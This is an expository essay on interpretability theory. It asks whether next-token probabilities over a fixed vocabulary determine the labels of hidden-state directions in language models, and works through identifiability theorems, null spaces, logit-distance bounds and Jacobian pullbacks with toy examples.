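# Whether a Fixed Token Vocabulary Anchors the Labels of Latent Concepts

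## Hidden vectors, output words and what it means to label a concept

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To do this, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no names attached. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, give names to directions in the space of these vectors. They report that one direction stands for French, another for the female sex, and another for sycophancy. The model's outputs, however, are readable pieces of text from a list that its builders drew up before training. The question is how far these output words determine what the hidden vectors should be called.

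### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "so long and thanks for" as an example. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, while "of" and "wasn't" get very little. To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again.

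The "words" a model outputs are actually tokens, fixed pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. In English, tokens are mostly whole words, because so much of the training text is English. Tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein, including three in "Trägheit" (inertia). A model's vocabulary is the complete list of its tokens. LLaMA-2, a Meta model used in many experiments in this area, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

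The model looks up one vector for each input token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard account, set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each layer adds two corrections to each vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the hidden state at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The unembedding has one row per token.

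Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the whole predictor in one line:

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. f(x) is the last hidden state as the unembedding receives it, and g(y) is the unembedding's row for y. The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results, which gives the logit. Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the entire vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The step from logits to probabilities is called the softmax. Because exponentials are always positive, even "wasn't" has a small probability after "so long and thanks for". Marconato and colleagues show that the usual text-generating transformers fit this formula exactly; where a model adds a constant to each token's score, one extra coordinate accounts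 for it.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and hidden states with two coordinates. After some text, its last hidden state is (−1, 2).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Probability | Change in logit for one step along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.64 | +1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | +1 |

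Softmax throws away part of what the logits contain. Add 5 to all four and the probabilities stay as they were. Only differences survive, and the difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(a) − g(b) )

Z(x) has cancelled out. In the table, the log-odds of "roi" against "king" and of "reine" against "queen" are both 2. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can calculate these log-odds without looking inside the model. For a single text, they are all the evidence the output gives about the hidden state.

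### Concepts and directions

The language of a text is not a token in it, yet it explains a good deal about which tokens come next. That makes it a latent concept: a variable that helps to explain the text or the model's computation without itself being one of the tokens. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat all text as the product of such variables. In their model the probability of the next token is a weighted average,

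p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

where c runs over the possible settings of the concepts and each setting counts in proportion to its probability given the text so far. If the text is almost certainly French, the French setting has nearly all the weight and "roi" profits from it. Liu and colleagues allow for concepts that never surface. A speaker's intent or tone can shape a sentence and still be absent from its words.

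*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses a narrower definition that is easier to work with. It defines a concept as anything that one can vary in isolation. For example, one can change English to French without changing the monarch's sex, which turns "king" into "roi" and "queen" into "reine". The paper also assumes that one can read the concept's value from the output word with certainty, so that "king" always means male. This assumption is reasonable when the concept is a word's language, but it fails when the concept is the word's tone.

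Suppose the difference between the rows for "roi" and "king" points in the same direction as the difference between the rows for "reine" and "queen", and likewise for every other such pair. Park and colleagues prove that the log-odds of each pair then depend on the hidden state in the same way, apart from a positive factor that can vary between pairs. In the toy model, both differences are (0, 1).

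The word "direction" covers two kinds of object here, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn against confusing them in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A difference between unembedding rows is a readout, which measures something about a hidden state through a dot product. A steering vector, which is added to a hidden state to change what the model does, is a displacement. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and in the toy model both are (0, 1), but they change differently when the hidden states are rewritten in other coordinates. If we double the second coordinate of every hidden state and halve the second coordinate of every unembedding row, all logits stay the same, but the displacement becomes (0, 2) and the readout becomes (0, ½). Their dot product is still 1.

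So a direction's effect on the tokens does not depend on the arbitrary choice that partly determines its coordinates. Adding tv to a hidden state adds t(v · g(y)) to the logit of each token y. The list of these changes, one for each token, is the direction's logit profile. The last column of the table is the logit profile of (0, 1), and the doubling and halving do not change it.

Some concepts have no single direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite work in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The language of a text is also an easier example in this respect, because it can have a single direction.

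An internal feature of a model is identifiable if it must be the same in any two models with the same output probabilities. It is identifiable up to a transformation, such as an invertible linear map like the doubling above, if it can differ between two such models only by a transformation of that kind. Marconato and colleagues, among others, have proved theorems of this weaker kind for the last hidden state.

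### The argument for anchored labels

The reason for thinking that a fixed vocabulary settles the names of hidden concepts goes like this:

1. The outputs are words with a fixed identity.
2. Hidden states affect the outputs only through the model's own weights.
3. So the outputs would expose any relabeling of hidden concepts that ignores the words.

Suppose a researcher labels the toy model's direction (0, 1) "female". The label doesn't change the model, but it implies that a step along the direction should raise the odds of "queen" against "king". The log-odds of that pair stay at −1 while "roi" gains on "king", so the outputs show that the label is wrong. Park and colleagues prove more generally that, under their definitions, adding a concept's direction to the hidden state shifts the odds towards that concept and doesn't change the odds for any concept that can vary independently of it.

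A label is anchored if replacing it with any other label would contradict the model's outputs. A concept is label-indeterminate if two different labels fit all the outputs equally well. In effect, the argument is that every label is anchored.

The example, though, also relies on knowledge from outside the model, namely that "female" goes with "queen". The reader supplies the rule for getting from a label to the expected outputs, and neither premise mentions it. This is probably the weakest point in the argument.

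Premise 1 depends on what "identity" covers. A token has a fixed place in the vocabulary and a fixed spelling. To find out whether it also has a fixed meaning, one would have to change or scramble the vocabulary and see which labels still hold. Marconato and colleagues restrict their theorems to models that share a single vocabulary, so the theorems assume this part of the premise.

Premise 2 is true by construction, since a hidden state has no other route to the output. How much it helps depends on the layer. A single known matrix maps the last hidden state to the logits, but an earlier hidden state affects them through all the remaining layers, where attention also spreads its influence to later positions in the text. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees of Park, Choe and Veitch hold only for the last layer, so citing them for the middle of a network goes beyond what was proved.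 For earlier layers, the premise is therefore only as useful as the methods for carrying token scores backwards, which lens methods do approximately.

Even if both premises are true, step 3 does not follow from them alone. Each concept must also affect the tokens in a way that we would not expect under any rival label. This is plausible for French. For a speaker's intent, or a concept that takes a phrase to express, it depends on how well single tokens or combinations of tokens name hidden concepts, and on whether two labelings ever fit equally well in real cases.

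### Three meanings of "label"

How much the argument proves also depends on what counts as a label. The term can mean a direction's logit profile, a short name someone gives the direction, or the thing in the world that the name refers to.

If a label is a logit profile, it is a list of numbers and involves no interpretation. The argument is then nearly trivial at the last layer, because two profiles that differ by more than a constant change the log-odds of some pair of tokens by different amounts and so produce different output probabilities.

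Researchers publish short names that compress the profiles a good deal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) illustrates current practice. It describes a direction both as a weighted sum of a few vectors that each belong to one token and as a list of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. A person then looks at the tokens and says what they have in common.

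The toy profile fits more than one label. "Roi" and "reine" rise while "king" and "queen" stay the same, so the direction could be labelled "French" or "begins with the letter r". Adding "man" and "homme" to the vocabulary would separate these two labels, since "homme" is French but does not begin with r. "Romance language" would still fit, at least until Spanish tokens were added. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens rules out a great many such alternatives, so real models are less ambiguous than a four-row table, but size alone does not remove the problem. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a single pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts, and that a concept may need a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph to express it. In the second case, even a perfectly known profile contains no entry that could serve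 as the concept's name.

The same name can also refer to two different things. Lee and colleagues give "gender" as an example. Park, Choe and Veitch used it for the change from "king" to "queen", whereas a team at Anthropic studied gender bias with whole sentences, such as one that begins with a question to a nurse. The two groups may not have been studying the same feature.

Sometimes the first labels people try for a concept are wrong. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts of its hidden states distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the readouts classified stones as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. The hidden states represented whether a stone belonged to the player whose turn it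 was, which no one would have seen clearly using the labels "black" and "white".

Words also refer to things in the world. "French" refers to a language that people speak, and "roi" to kings. In the softmax formula, however, y is only an index into a list. Marconato and colleagues note that the linear relations they study could hold among any strings. For example, the difference between the rows for "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference between those for "tqsqil2h" and "khdo5zof". Replacing the tokens in the toy model with these four strings would leave every number in the table unchanged. The relations that researchers do find tend to involve meaningful words, and Marconato and colleagues think that they likely reflect regularities in the text that people write. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a reader who has never met the word "difficult" can work out from its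 neighbours that it means something like "hard", although they add that contact with the world, or with images of it, can help to build more powerful models. "Roi" is a word for kings because of the way French speakers use it, and two models could share every entry of a logit profile even if people used the words in one vocabulary and nobody used those in the other.

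## What next-token probabilities fix in the last hidden state

Two models could give identical next-token probabilities after every text and still have quite different internal vectors. A label for a direction in one model would then be of little use in the other, unless something relates the two sets of vectors. At the last layer, a single matrix maps the hidden state to the logits, so we can work out exactly how different the vectors can be.

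### Why only differences between rows matter

Choose any token as a reference point, or pivot, and write it y0. By the earlier formula, the log-odds of another token y against the pivot are

log [ p(y | x) / p(y0 | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y0) )

The output probabilities therefore fix these products, and we can also recover the probabilities from the products. Exponentiating every token's product and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the full list of probabilities. The pivot's own product is 0, so its exponential is 1. Nothing about f or g affects the output except through these products. Any token can serve as the pivot, since subtracting one token's product from another's gives the log-odds between those two.

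It follows that adding the same vector c to every row changes nothing, because c cancels from every difference. Nor does it matter if we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix M and every row by M⁻ᵀ, the transpose of M's inverse. A matrix can cross from one side of a dot product to the other as long as we transpose it, so

Mf(x) · M⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x) · MᵀM⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x) · g(y)

Doubling a coordinate of the hidden states and halving it in the unembedding rows, as in the earlier toy model, is a simple case of this freedom. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) calls the freedom a "gauge", the physics term for a choice of coordinates with no observable effect. Whitening, which people apply on purpose, is another case. It transforms the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, and the predictions stay the same as long as the unembedding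 changes to match.

### The linear theorem

It is harder to show that nothing else could change without altering the probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this under one condition, and the proof is short. Suppose two models, each with d coordinates, give the same probabilities after every text. Then their products agree for every token:

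f′(x) · ( g′(y) − g′(y0) ) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y0) )

Pick d tokens besides the pivot. Stack their row differences into a square matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations now read L′f′(x) = Lf(x), and if L′ has an inverse,

f′(x) = L′⁻¹L f(x)

The matrix L′⁻¹L depends on the token rows but not on the text, so the same linear map takes the first model's hidden states to the second's for every input. The argument doesn't depend on how the networks compute their hidden states, so the two could differ in depth or architecture.

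The condition, called diversity, requires d tokens for which L and L′ are both invertible. The vocabulary must therefore contain at least d + 1 tokens, whose rows differ from one another in d independent ways. Marconato and colleagues also require the hidden states to span all d dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates in its hidden state and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. If it meets the condition, 769 well-chosen tokens are enough to calculate the map to any equivalent model of the same width, and the other 49,488 rows must be consistent with that map.

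Roeder and colleagues stated the theorem with one matrix for the hidden states and another for the rows. Marconato and colleagues give a form that relates the two matrices. If M acts on the hidden states, M⁻ᵀ must act on the row differences. Labels depend on this relation. However, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the theorem only relates two learned representations to each other, not to whatever variables produced the text.

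### Hot, cold, up and down

Consider a model with four tokens, "hot", "cold", "up" and "down", and a two-dimensional hidden state, (2, 1). The matrix M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second coordinate to the first, which changes the hidden state to (3, 1). The inverse transpose of M, [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], changes the rows for "hot" and "cold" but not those for "up" and "down".

| Token | Original row | Transformed row | Logit in both models | Probability in both |
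|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.70 |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.01 |
| up | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 |
| down | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.03 |

We can also recover M from this table by following the theorem's proof. With "down" as the pivot, the row differences for "hot" and "up" are (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the original model, and (1, 0) and (0, 2) in the transformed one. Each pair forms the rows of a matrix. Multiplying the inverse of the second matrix by the first gives [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which is M.

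M transforms all the rows together, but each row still belongs to the same token. The row for "hot" has different numbers in the transformed model but still produces the logit of "hot". Directions also keep their profiles. A step v in the original model corresponds to the step Mv in the transformed one, and the two steps change every token's logit by the same amount because Mv · M⁻ᵀg(y) = v · g(y). For example, the step (0, 1) in the original model raises the logit of "up" by 1, lowers the logit of "down" by 1 and doesn't change the logits of the temperature words. The corresponding step in the transformed model is (1, 1), which has the same effects.

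A label attached to a coordinate does not survive a change of coordinates. Suppose M instead flips the sign of the first coordinate. The hidden state is now (−2, 1) and the row for "hot" is (−1, 0), but the model still predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.70. Anyone who had named the positive end of the first coordinate "hot" would have to rename it "cold". The description "the direction that raises 'hot' against 'cold'" is true of both models, although the direction has different coordinates in each. A fixed vocabulary therefore seems to anchor labels at the last layer, in the sense that no linear change of coordinates can make the direction that favours "hot" into one that favours "cold".

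Next-token probabilities do not fix angles or lengths. The rows for "hot" and "up" are at right angles in the original model and at 135 degrees in the transformed one. A researcher who took the right angle as evidence that temperature and height are unrelated concepts would not find that evidence in the transformed model, even though its outputs are identical.

### Reading is not steering

Adding the row for "hot" to the hidden state as a steering vector raises the logit of "hot" in both models, but in the transformed model it also changes the logits of "up" and "down". In the original model, the state moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1). "Hot" rises from 2 to 3, "cold" falls from −2 to −3, and "up" and "down" stay at 1 and −1. In the transformed model, adding the row (1, −1) moves the state from (3, 1) to (4, 0). "Hot" rises from 2 to 4, but "up" falls from 1 to 0 and "down" rises from −1 to 0,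 so "up" goes from being about seven times as likely as "down" to equally likely.

The common shift alone can cause the same problem. Adding (0, −1) to every row while keeping the original hidden states leaves all next-token probabilities unchanged. But the row for "hot" is now (1, −1), and adding it to the state removes the preference for "up", as before.

Yao, Li and Liu's distinction between readouts and displacements explains why. Under M, a displacement of the hidden state is multiplied by M, while a row, which is a readout, is multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. Adding a row to a state treats a readout as a displacement, which is safe only in coordinates where the two coincide. To find a displacement that raises "hot" against "cold" and leaves "up" and "down" alone, one takes the rows for all four tokens and solves for the step whose products with the row differences have the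 required values. In both models here, that step is a multiple of (1, 0), which is not the row of any token in the transformed model. So the probabilities fix how to steer, but only through the whole set of rows.

### When the rows leave something out

The diversity condition rules out hidden states with parts that have no effect on the output. It also limits the comparison to models of equal width, although models trained on the same text often differ in width. Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues removes both restrictions.

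Let F be the space that a model's hidden states span and G the space that its row differences span. Some directions in F may be perpendicular to everything in G, and a hidden state can contain any amount of them without changing a single product. The theorem removes such parts from the hidden states, and removes from the rows whatever the hidden states never touch. The number of dimensions that remain is the model's effective complexity:

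effective complexity = dim F − dim( F ∩ G⊥ )

where G⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to all of G. Two models have the same next-token probabilities if and only if their effective complexities are equal and invertible linear maps connect what remains of their hidden states and what remains of their rows. The maps must also fit together so that every product comes out the same, much as M and M⁻ᵀ do.

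Effective complexity is the rank of a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every token, filled with log-odds against the pivot. This rank is the smallest number of coordinates that could generate the table. Because the table contains only outputs, its rank depends only on the probabilities, not on the particular model that produced them. A model with 3,000 coordinates and one with 2,000 can therefore produce exactly the same probabilities, provided that the rank is 2,000 or less.

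Marconato and colleagues prove that certain linear properties, including some that concern yes-or-no questions, hold either in all equivalent models or in none. Parallel differences between rows are only partly preserved. If the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between the rows for "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the two differences must be parallel in an equivalent model only within the span of the hidden states. Their components outside that span can point in unrelated directions.

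### Directions that no token reads

Suppose the original hot/cold model has a third coordinate, with a 0 there in every row. The hidden state is then (2, 1, s), and no logit depends on s. This leftover coordinate could be zero, the length of the text, a random number, or 1 whenever the text is sarcastic. In the last case, a researcher could train a perfectly accurate sarcasm detector on this model's hidden states, but the detector would fail on another model with the same probabilities after every text. The direction's logit profile is all zeros, so "sarcasm", "length" and "noise" fit the outputs equally well, and the coordinate is label-indeterminate.

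The set of such directions is called the null space of the unembedding. A nonzero one must exist if the unembedding's rank is lower than the number of coordinates in the hidden state, as when the vocabulary has fewer tokens than the hidden state has coordinates. But a direction outside the null space can also leave the probabilities unchanged. Marconato and colleagues construct a model whose unembedding has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the hidden state adds the same number to every logit, so softmax cancels it. They then add a rapidly oscillating cosine to that coordinate, which leaves the probabilities the same but distorts the hidden states in a way no linear map can undo. The directions that never affect the probabilities therefore form the null space of the row differences, or equivalently of the unembedding after one subtracts the average row from every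 row.

Real models have far more tokens than hidden-state coordinates, which suggests that they should have no null space. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists 201,088 tokens for 2,880 coordinates in GPT-OSS-120B, 256,000 for 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 151,936 for 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With roughly 70 to 110 rows per coordinate, it would be a strange coincidence if every row were orthogonal to the same direction. Roeder and colleagues argue more generally that neural networks start training from random weights, and that randomly placed rows have zero probability of failing to span the space.

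Published plots also give indirect evidence that models don't make heavy use of their freedom to distort unread directions. Many of these plots use principal component analysis, which displays vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Marconato and colleagues reason that heavy distortion would dominate the plots and hide the parallel lines that people keep finding in them. Their theorem doesn't establish why this doesn't happen, but they suggest that the widths people choose may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training algorithm or the architecture favours undistorted solutions.

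### What trained models do with weakly read directions

A direction in the hidden state can also have a nonzero but negligible effect on the logits. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and assigns each a singular value, which for the unembedding matrix measures how much the logits change in response to a step of length one. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, computed these values for GPT-2 Small and found a sharp drop to almost zero around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on any logit, even though the matrix has 50,257 rows. The probability argument is correct about exact rank, but an inverse that depends on singular values this small would magnify even slight errors in the logits.

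GPT-2 Small uses these directions. Some neurons in its last layer have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely into the near-null space. Training penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons did something valuable. They looked at LayerNorm, the operation applied to the last hidden state just before the unembedding. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A large number in an unread coordinate increases the standard deviation, which shrinks all the other coordinates.

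Suppose a simplified version of the hot/cold model divides the state by its length before multiplying it by the rows. With s = 0, the state (2, 1, s) produces logits of 0.89 for "hot" and 0.45 for "up". With s = 2, the logits are 0.67 and 0.33. "Hot" is still the most likely token, and its logit is still twice that of "up", but increasing the third coordinate has weakened every preference and made the model less confident.

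To test this on the real model, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant greatly reduced the effect of the six neurons they had picked out, in some cases to a small fraction, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found neurons of this kind in LLaMA-2 7B, where they write mostly to the 40 or so weakest directions out of about 4,000, and obtained broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models.

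Multiplying such a neuron's output weights by the unembedding, a standard way to find out which tokens a neuron promotes, gives an almost flat list that doesn't reveal its function. But the neuron does affect the probabilities, so the outputs still constrain its label. "Confidence" fits, but "sarcasm" doesn't unless sarcasm happens to make the model unsure. A coordinate that the unembedding doesn't read can be changed freely only after LayerNorm, in the vector that the unembedding receives. Before LayerNorm, the only change that never has any effect is adding the same number to every coordinate, because LayerNorm subtracts the average.

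Singular values need care as evidence because the probabilities don't fix them either. Dividing one coordinate of every row by 1,000 and multiplying that coordinate of every hidden state by 1,000 can make a singular value collapse while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. This is less of a concern in GPT-2, where LayerNorm limits the length of the hidden states, so a tiny singular value does mean a tiny effect. Miyashita reports the twenty largest singular values for each of the three newer models, and they fall off at very different rates. The top two are 410 and 107 in Gemma-2-2B, 135 and 23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 22 and 11 in GPT-OSS-120B. These values show how unevenly the models weight their strongest directions, but not whether the weakest ones are close to zero as in GPT-2. The calculation also doesn't subtract the average row from the matrix, so some of the dominance of the first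 value may come from the part that softmax cancels.

Directions that the unembedding reads weakly may matter more before the last layer. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls them "dark". In its experiments, filters remove the darkest directions from the hidden states after a layer, or from the output of a single feed-forward network, a twentieth of the dimensions at a time. This tests whether the dark signals are leftover noise, which the model should be able to lose and still predict text about as well. The paper links them to attention sinks, positions in the text that draw attention from many other positions. A later layer can read a direction that the unembedding reads only weakly, so a flat logit profile in the middle of a network is poor evidence that a direction does nothing.

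No later layer processes the last hidden state unless the model feeds it back in. Some recent models do this to "think" for several steps without choosing a token. Hong proves that good next-token prediction does not guarantee accuracy over these steps. The proof uses a hidden state with two parts, T and s. T contains everything needed for the best possible prediction of the next token. The unembedding ignores s, which changes at each step by a random amount with mean squared size ρ. A map that predicts the next hidden state can do no better than leave s unchanged, so after H steps on its own outputs, its expected squared error in s is Hρ.

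This is a constructed process, not a measurement of drift in a trained model. The drift here is harmless because s never influences T. In a real network, the fed-back state passes through all the layers again, and they can mix the two. The unread part would then affect the tokens indirectly, so the outputs would carry some information about it, but the unembedding alone would no longer be enough to determine what.

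### Capacity and vocabulary

All of these theorems assume two models with exactly the same probabilities. Models trained on the same text might satisfy this in practice. If both are large enough to represent the true probabilities of that text, and training finds the optimum for both, then both learn the true probabilities and therefore match each other. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. A model's width limits the rank of its log-odds table, and possibly no finite width is enough for the true table. Softmax also gives every token a nonzero probability, so no model of this form can match the true probability of zero for the many continuations that never occur in human text.

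*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers whose true class probabilities depend on hidden variables through a softmax. If the classifier's width is at least the rank of that dependence, its optimal representation is a linear function of the variables plus an arbitrary term in the null space. A narrower classifier leaves an error, and its optimal representation is also generally nonlinear. An experiment with a rank of 8 confirmed this change. At widths below 8, a nonlinear network fitted the probabilities better than a linear one, and from 8 upwards both fitted them almost perfectly. It is unclear whether language models are above or below their own threshold. If they are below it, the theorem of Marconato and colleagues still holds, since it applies to any two models with equal outputs, but we lose the simplest reason to think that separately trained models have equal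 outputs.

The two models must also have the same vocabulary for "the same probabilities" to have a meaning. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that, for models with different vocabularies, a version of their result holds for the shared tokens. This is plausible because the derivation only compares log-odds between pairs of tokens. However, the log-odds between shared tokens would have to depend on all the dimensions of interest, since the comparison would miss any direction that affects only the unshared tokens.

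### Models that are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never agree exactly. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent hidden states depends on how we measure closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Training a model to predict text amounts to reducing its KL divergence from the text's true distribution.

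Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's hidden states into the other's. In a two-dimensional example, the token rows are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, and each hidden state lies close to the spoke of the token it predicts. A second model has the same spokes in a different order, and each cluster of hidden states moves with its spoke. As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same token after every text, so the KL divergence approaches zero. The spokes remain in different orders, and for some rearrangements no linear map can turn one wheel into the other.

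In a simulation of this construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation between the hidden states stayed at 0.001 or lower throughout. This measure of similarity is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of vectors exactly.

Every token in this example keeps its own cluster, so the token names still apply, but each token has different neighbours in the second model. A step towards one spoke also raises the logits of its neighbours, so the logit profile differs between the models. The differences are in the entries for improbable tokens, which barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. Their logits for it, relative to the most probable token, differ by about 7, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Someone who names a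 direction after the tokens at the top of its logit profile could be relying on these entries.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, which use the same softmax formula with classes instead of tokens. They trained networks with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. "Truck" and "automobile" were neighbours in every run, but the class on the other side of "truck" was "ship" in one run and "horse" in another. The mean canonical correlation between these two runs was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two networks' predicted distributions were not close. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, even though their test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. Ten classes in two dimensions are also much more tightly constrained than tokens in a language model.

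A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, centre each model's logits so that they add up to zero, then take the root-mean-square distance between the two lists, which counts an improbable token as much as a probable one. If this distance is small enough, the two models' hidden states must be close to a linear map of each other. How small it has to be depends on how much the logits vary along the weakest of the d directions that produce them. In a model with a near-null space like GPT-2's, this variation is presumably tiny, so the bound would constrain the hidden state as a whole very little. It might still be useful for the part that strongly affects the logits.

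The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability ever falls below some floor τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ ( 4 (log τ)² / τ ) × KL divergence

In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/32,000, so the factor in front is at least about 14 million. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, so the factor is even larger. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is not useful in practice, and they show that its dependence on τ cannot be much improved.

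The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Nielsen and colleagues trained a student to minimise the KL divergence on SUB, an image dataset with labelled attributes. The student lost much of the teacher's structure, and simple linear classifiers could no longer accurately recover the attributes from its hidden states. A student trained on logit distance preserved the attributes far better. So a concept can have a direction in one model but not in another with closely matching predictions, in which case the second model has no direction to label. The experiments used images and synthetic data, so whether distilled language models show the same loss remains an open question.

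Experiments suggest that large language models may be much closer to linear equivalence than the theorems can guarantee. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data, including small word-prediction models with two-dimensional hidden states. They found that a linear map fitted after training matched each pair's representations more closely as the amount of data, network size and training time increased. In the synthetic experiments of Nielsen and colleagues, networks with 256 units per layer ended up with more similar hidden states than networks with 16, and varied less from run to run. The 2025 paper's bound uses another measure of closeness and is informative only when that distance is below 1/(2d), or 0.00065 for the width of GPT-2 Small. The CIFAR-10 networks were much too far apart for it to apply. The bound also covers only the last hidden state and the unembedding.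 Extending it to earlier layers would require identifiability theorems for those layers, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

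## Carrying word labels back to earlier layers

Dozens of layers may separate a middle layer from the output tokens, and each one combines and nonlinearly transforms its input. Words can still label directions in a middle layer, but only given some account of what the later layers do.

### What the next layer can undo

If we multiply every hidden state at one middle layer of a trained model by an invertible matrix A, and alter the next layer so that it first multiplies its input by A⁻¹, all later hidden states and output probabilities stay the same. Much of this correction can be built into the next layer's weights by replacing each matrix W that multiplies the hidden state with WA⁻¹. In a transformer, the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and the normalisation between layers would also have to undo A. Some changes of basis therefore require changes to the standard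 design, but the outputs don't rule them out.

A middle layer could change its hidden states in any reversible way, even a nonlinear one, as long as the following layers computed the inverse. A nonlinear change is impossible at the last layer, because the logits depend linearly on the hidden state there.

nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* raised the possibility that each layer begins by rotating its input arbitrarily, but gave two reasons why trained models mostly don't do this. Skip connections make it easy for a layer to leave its input nearly unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons depend on the transformer's architecture and training, so a model built differently could have the same outputs but a different basis at every layer.

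### Pulling a row back

We can still ask what a small step at the middle layer does to the tokens. Let J be the Jacobian of the last hidden state with respect to the middle one, that is, the matrix of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which coordinate i of the last state changes with coordinate j of the middle state. A small step δ moves the last hidden state by about Jδ, so the logit of token y changes by about

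g(y) · Jδ = ( Jᵀg(y) ) · δ

The vector Jᵀg(y) is the token's unembedding row carried back to the middle layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) calls an averaged version of this vector a "pullback".

Changing the basis of the middle layer by A turns the step δ into Aδ, the Jacobian J into JA⁻¹, and the pulled-back row Jᵀg(y) into A⁻ᵀJᵀg(y). The changes to the step and the row cancel in their dot product, as M and M⁻ᵀ do at the last layer, so the effect on the token is the same in every basis. This also holds for a nonlinear change, with A as its derivative at the current hidden state.

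Suppose the later layers of the hot/cold model swap the two coordinates. A middle state of (1, 2) then becomes the last state (2, 1) from before, with a logit of 2 for "hot" and 1 for "up". The second column of numbers below uses A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

| | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| Middle hidden state | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Step | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Pulled-back row for "hot" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
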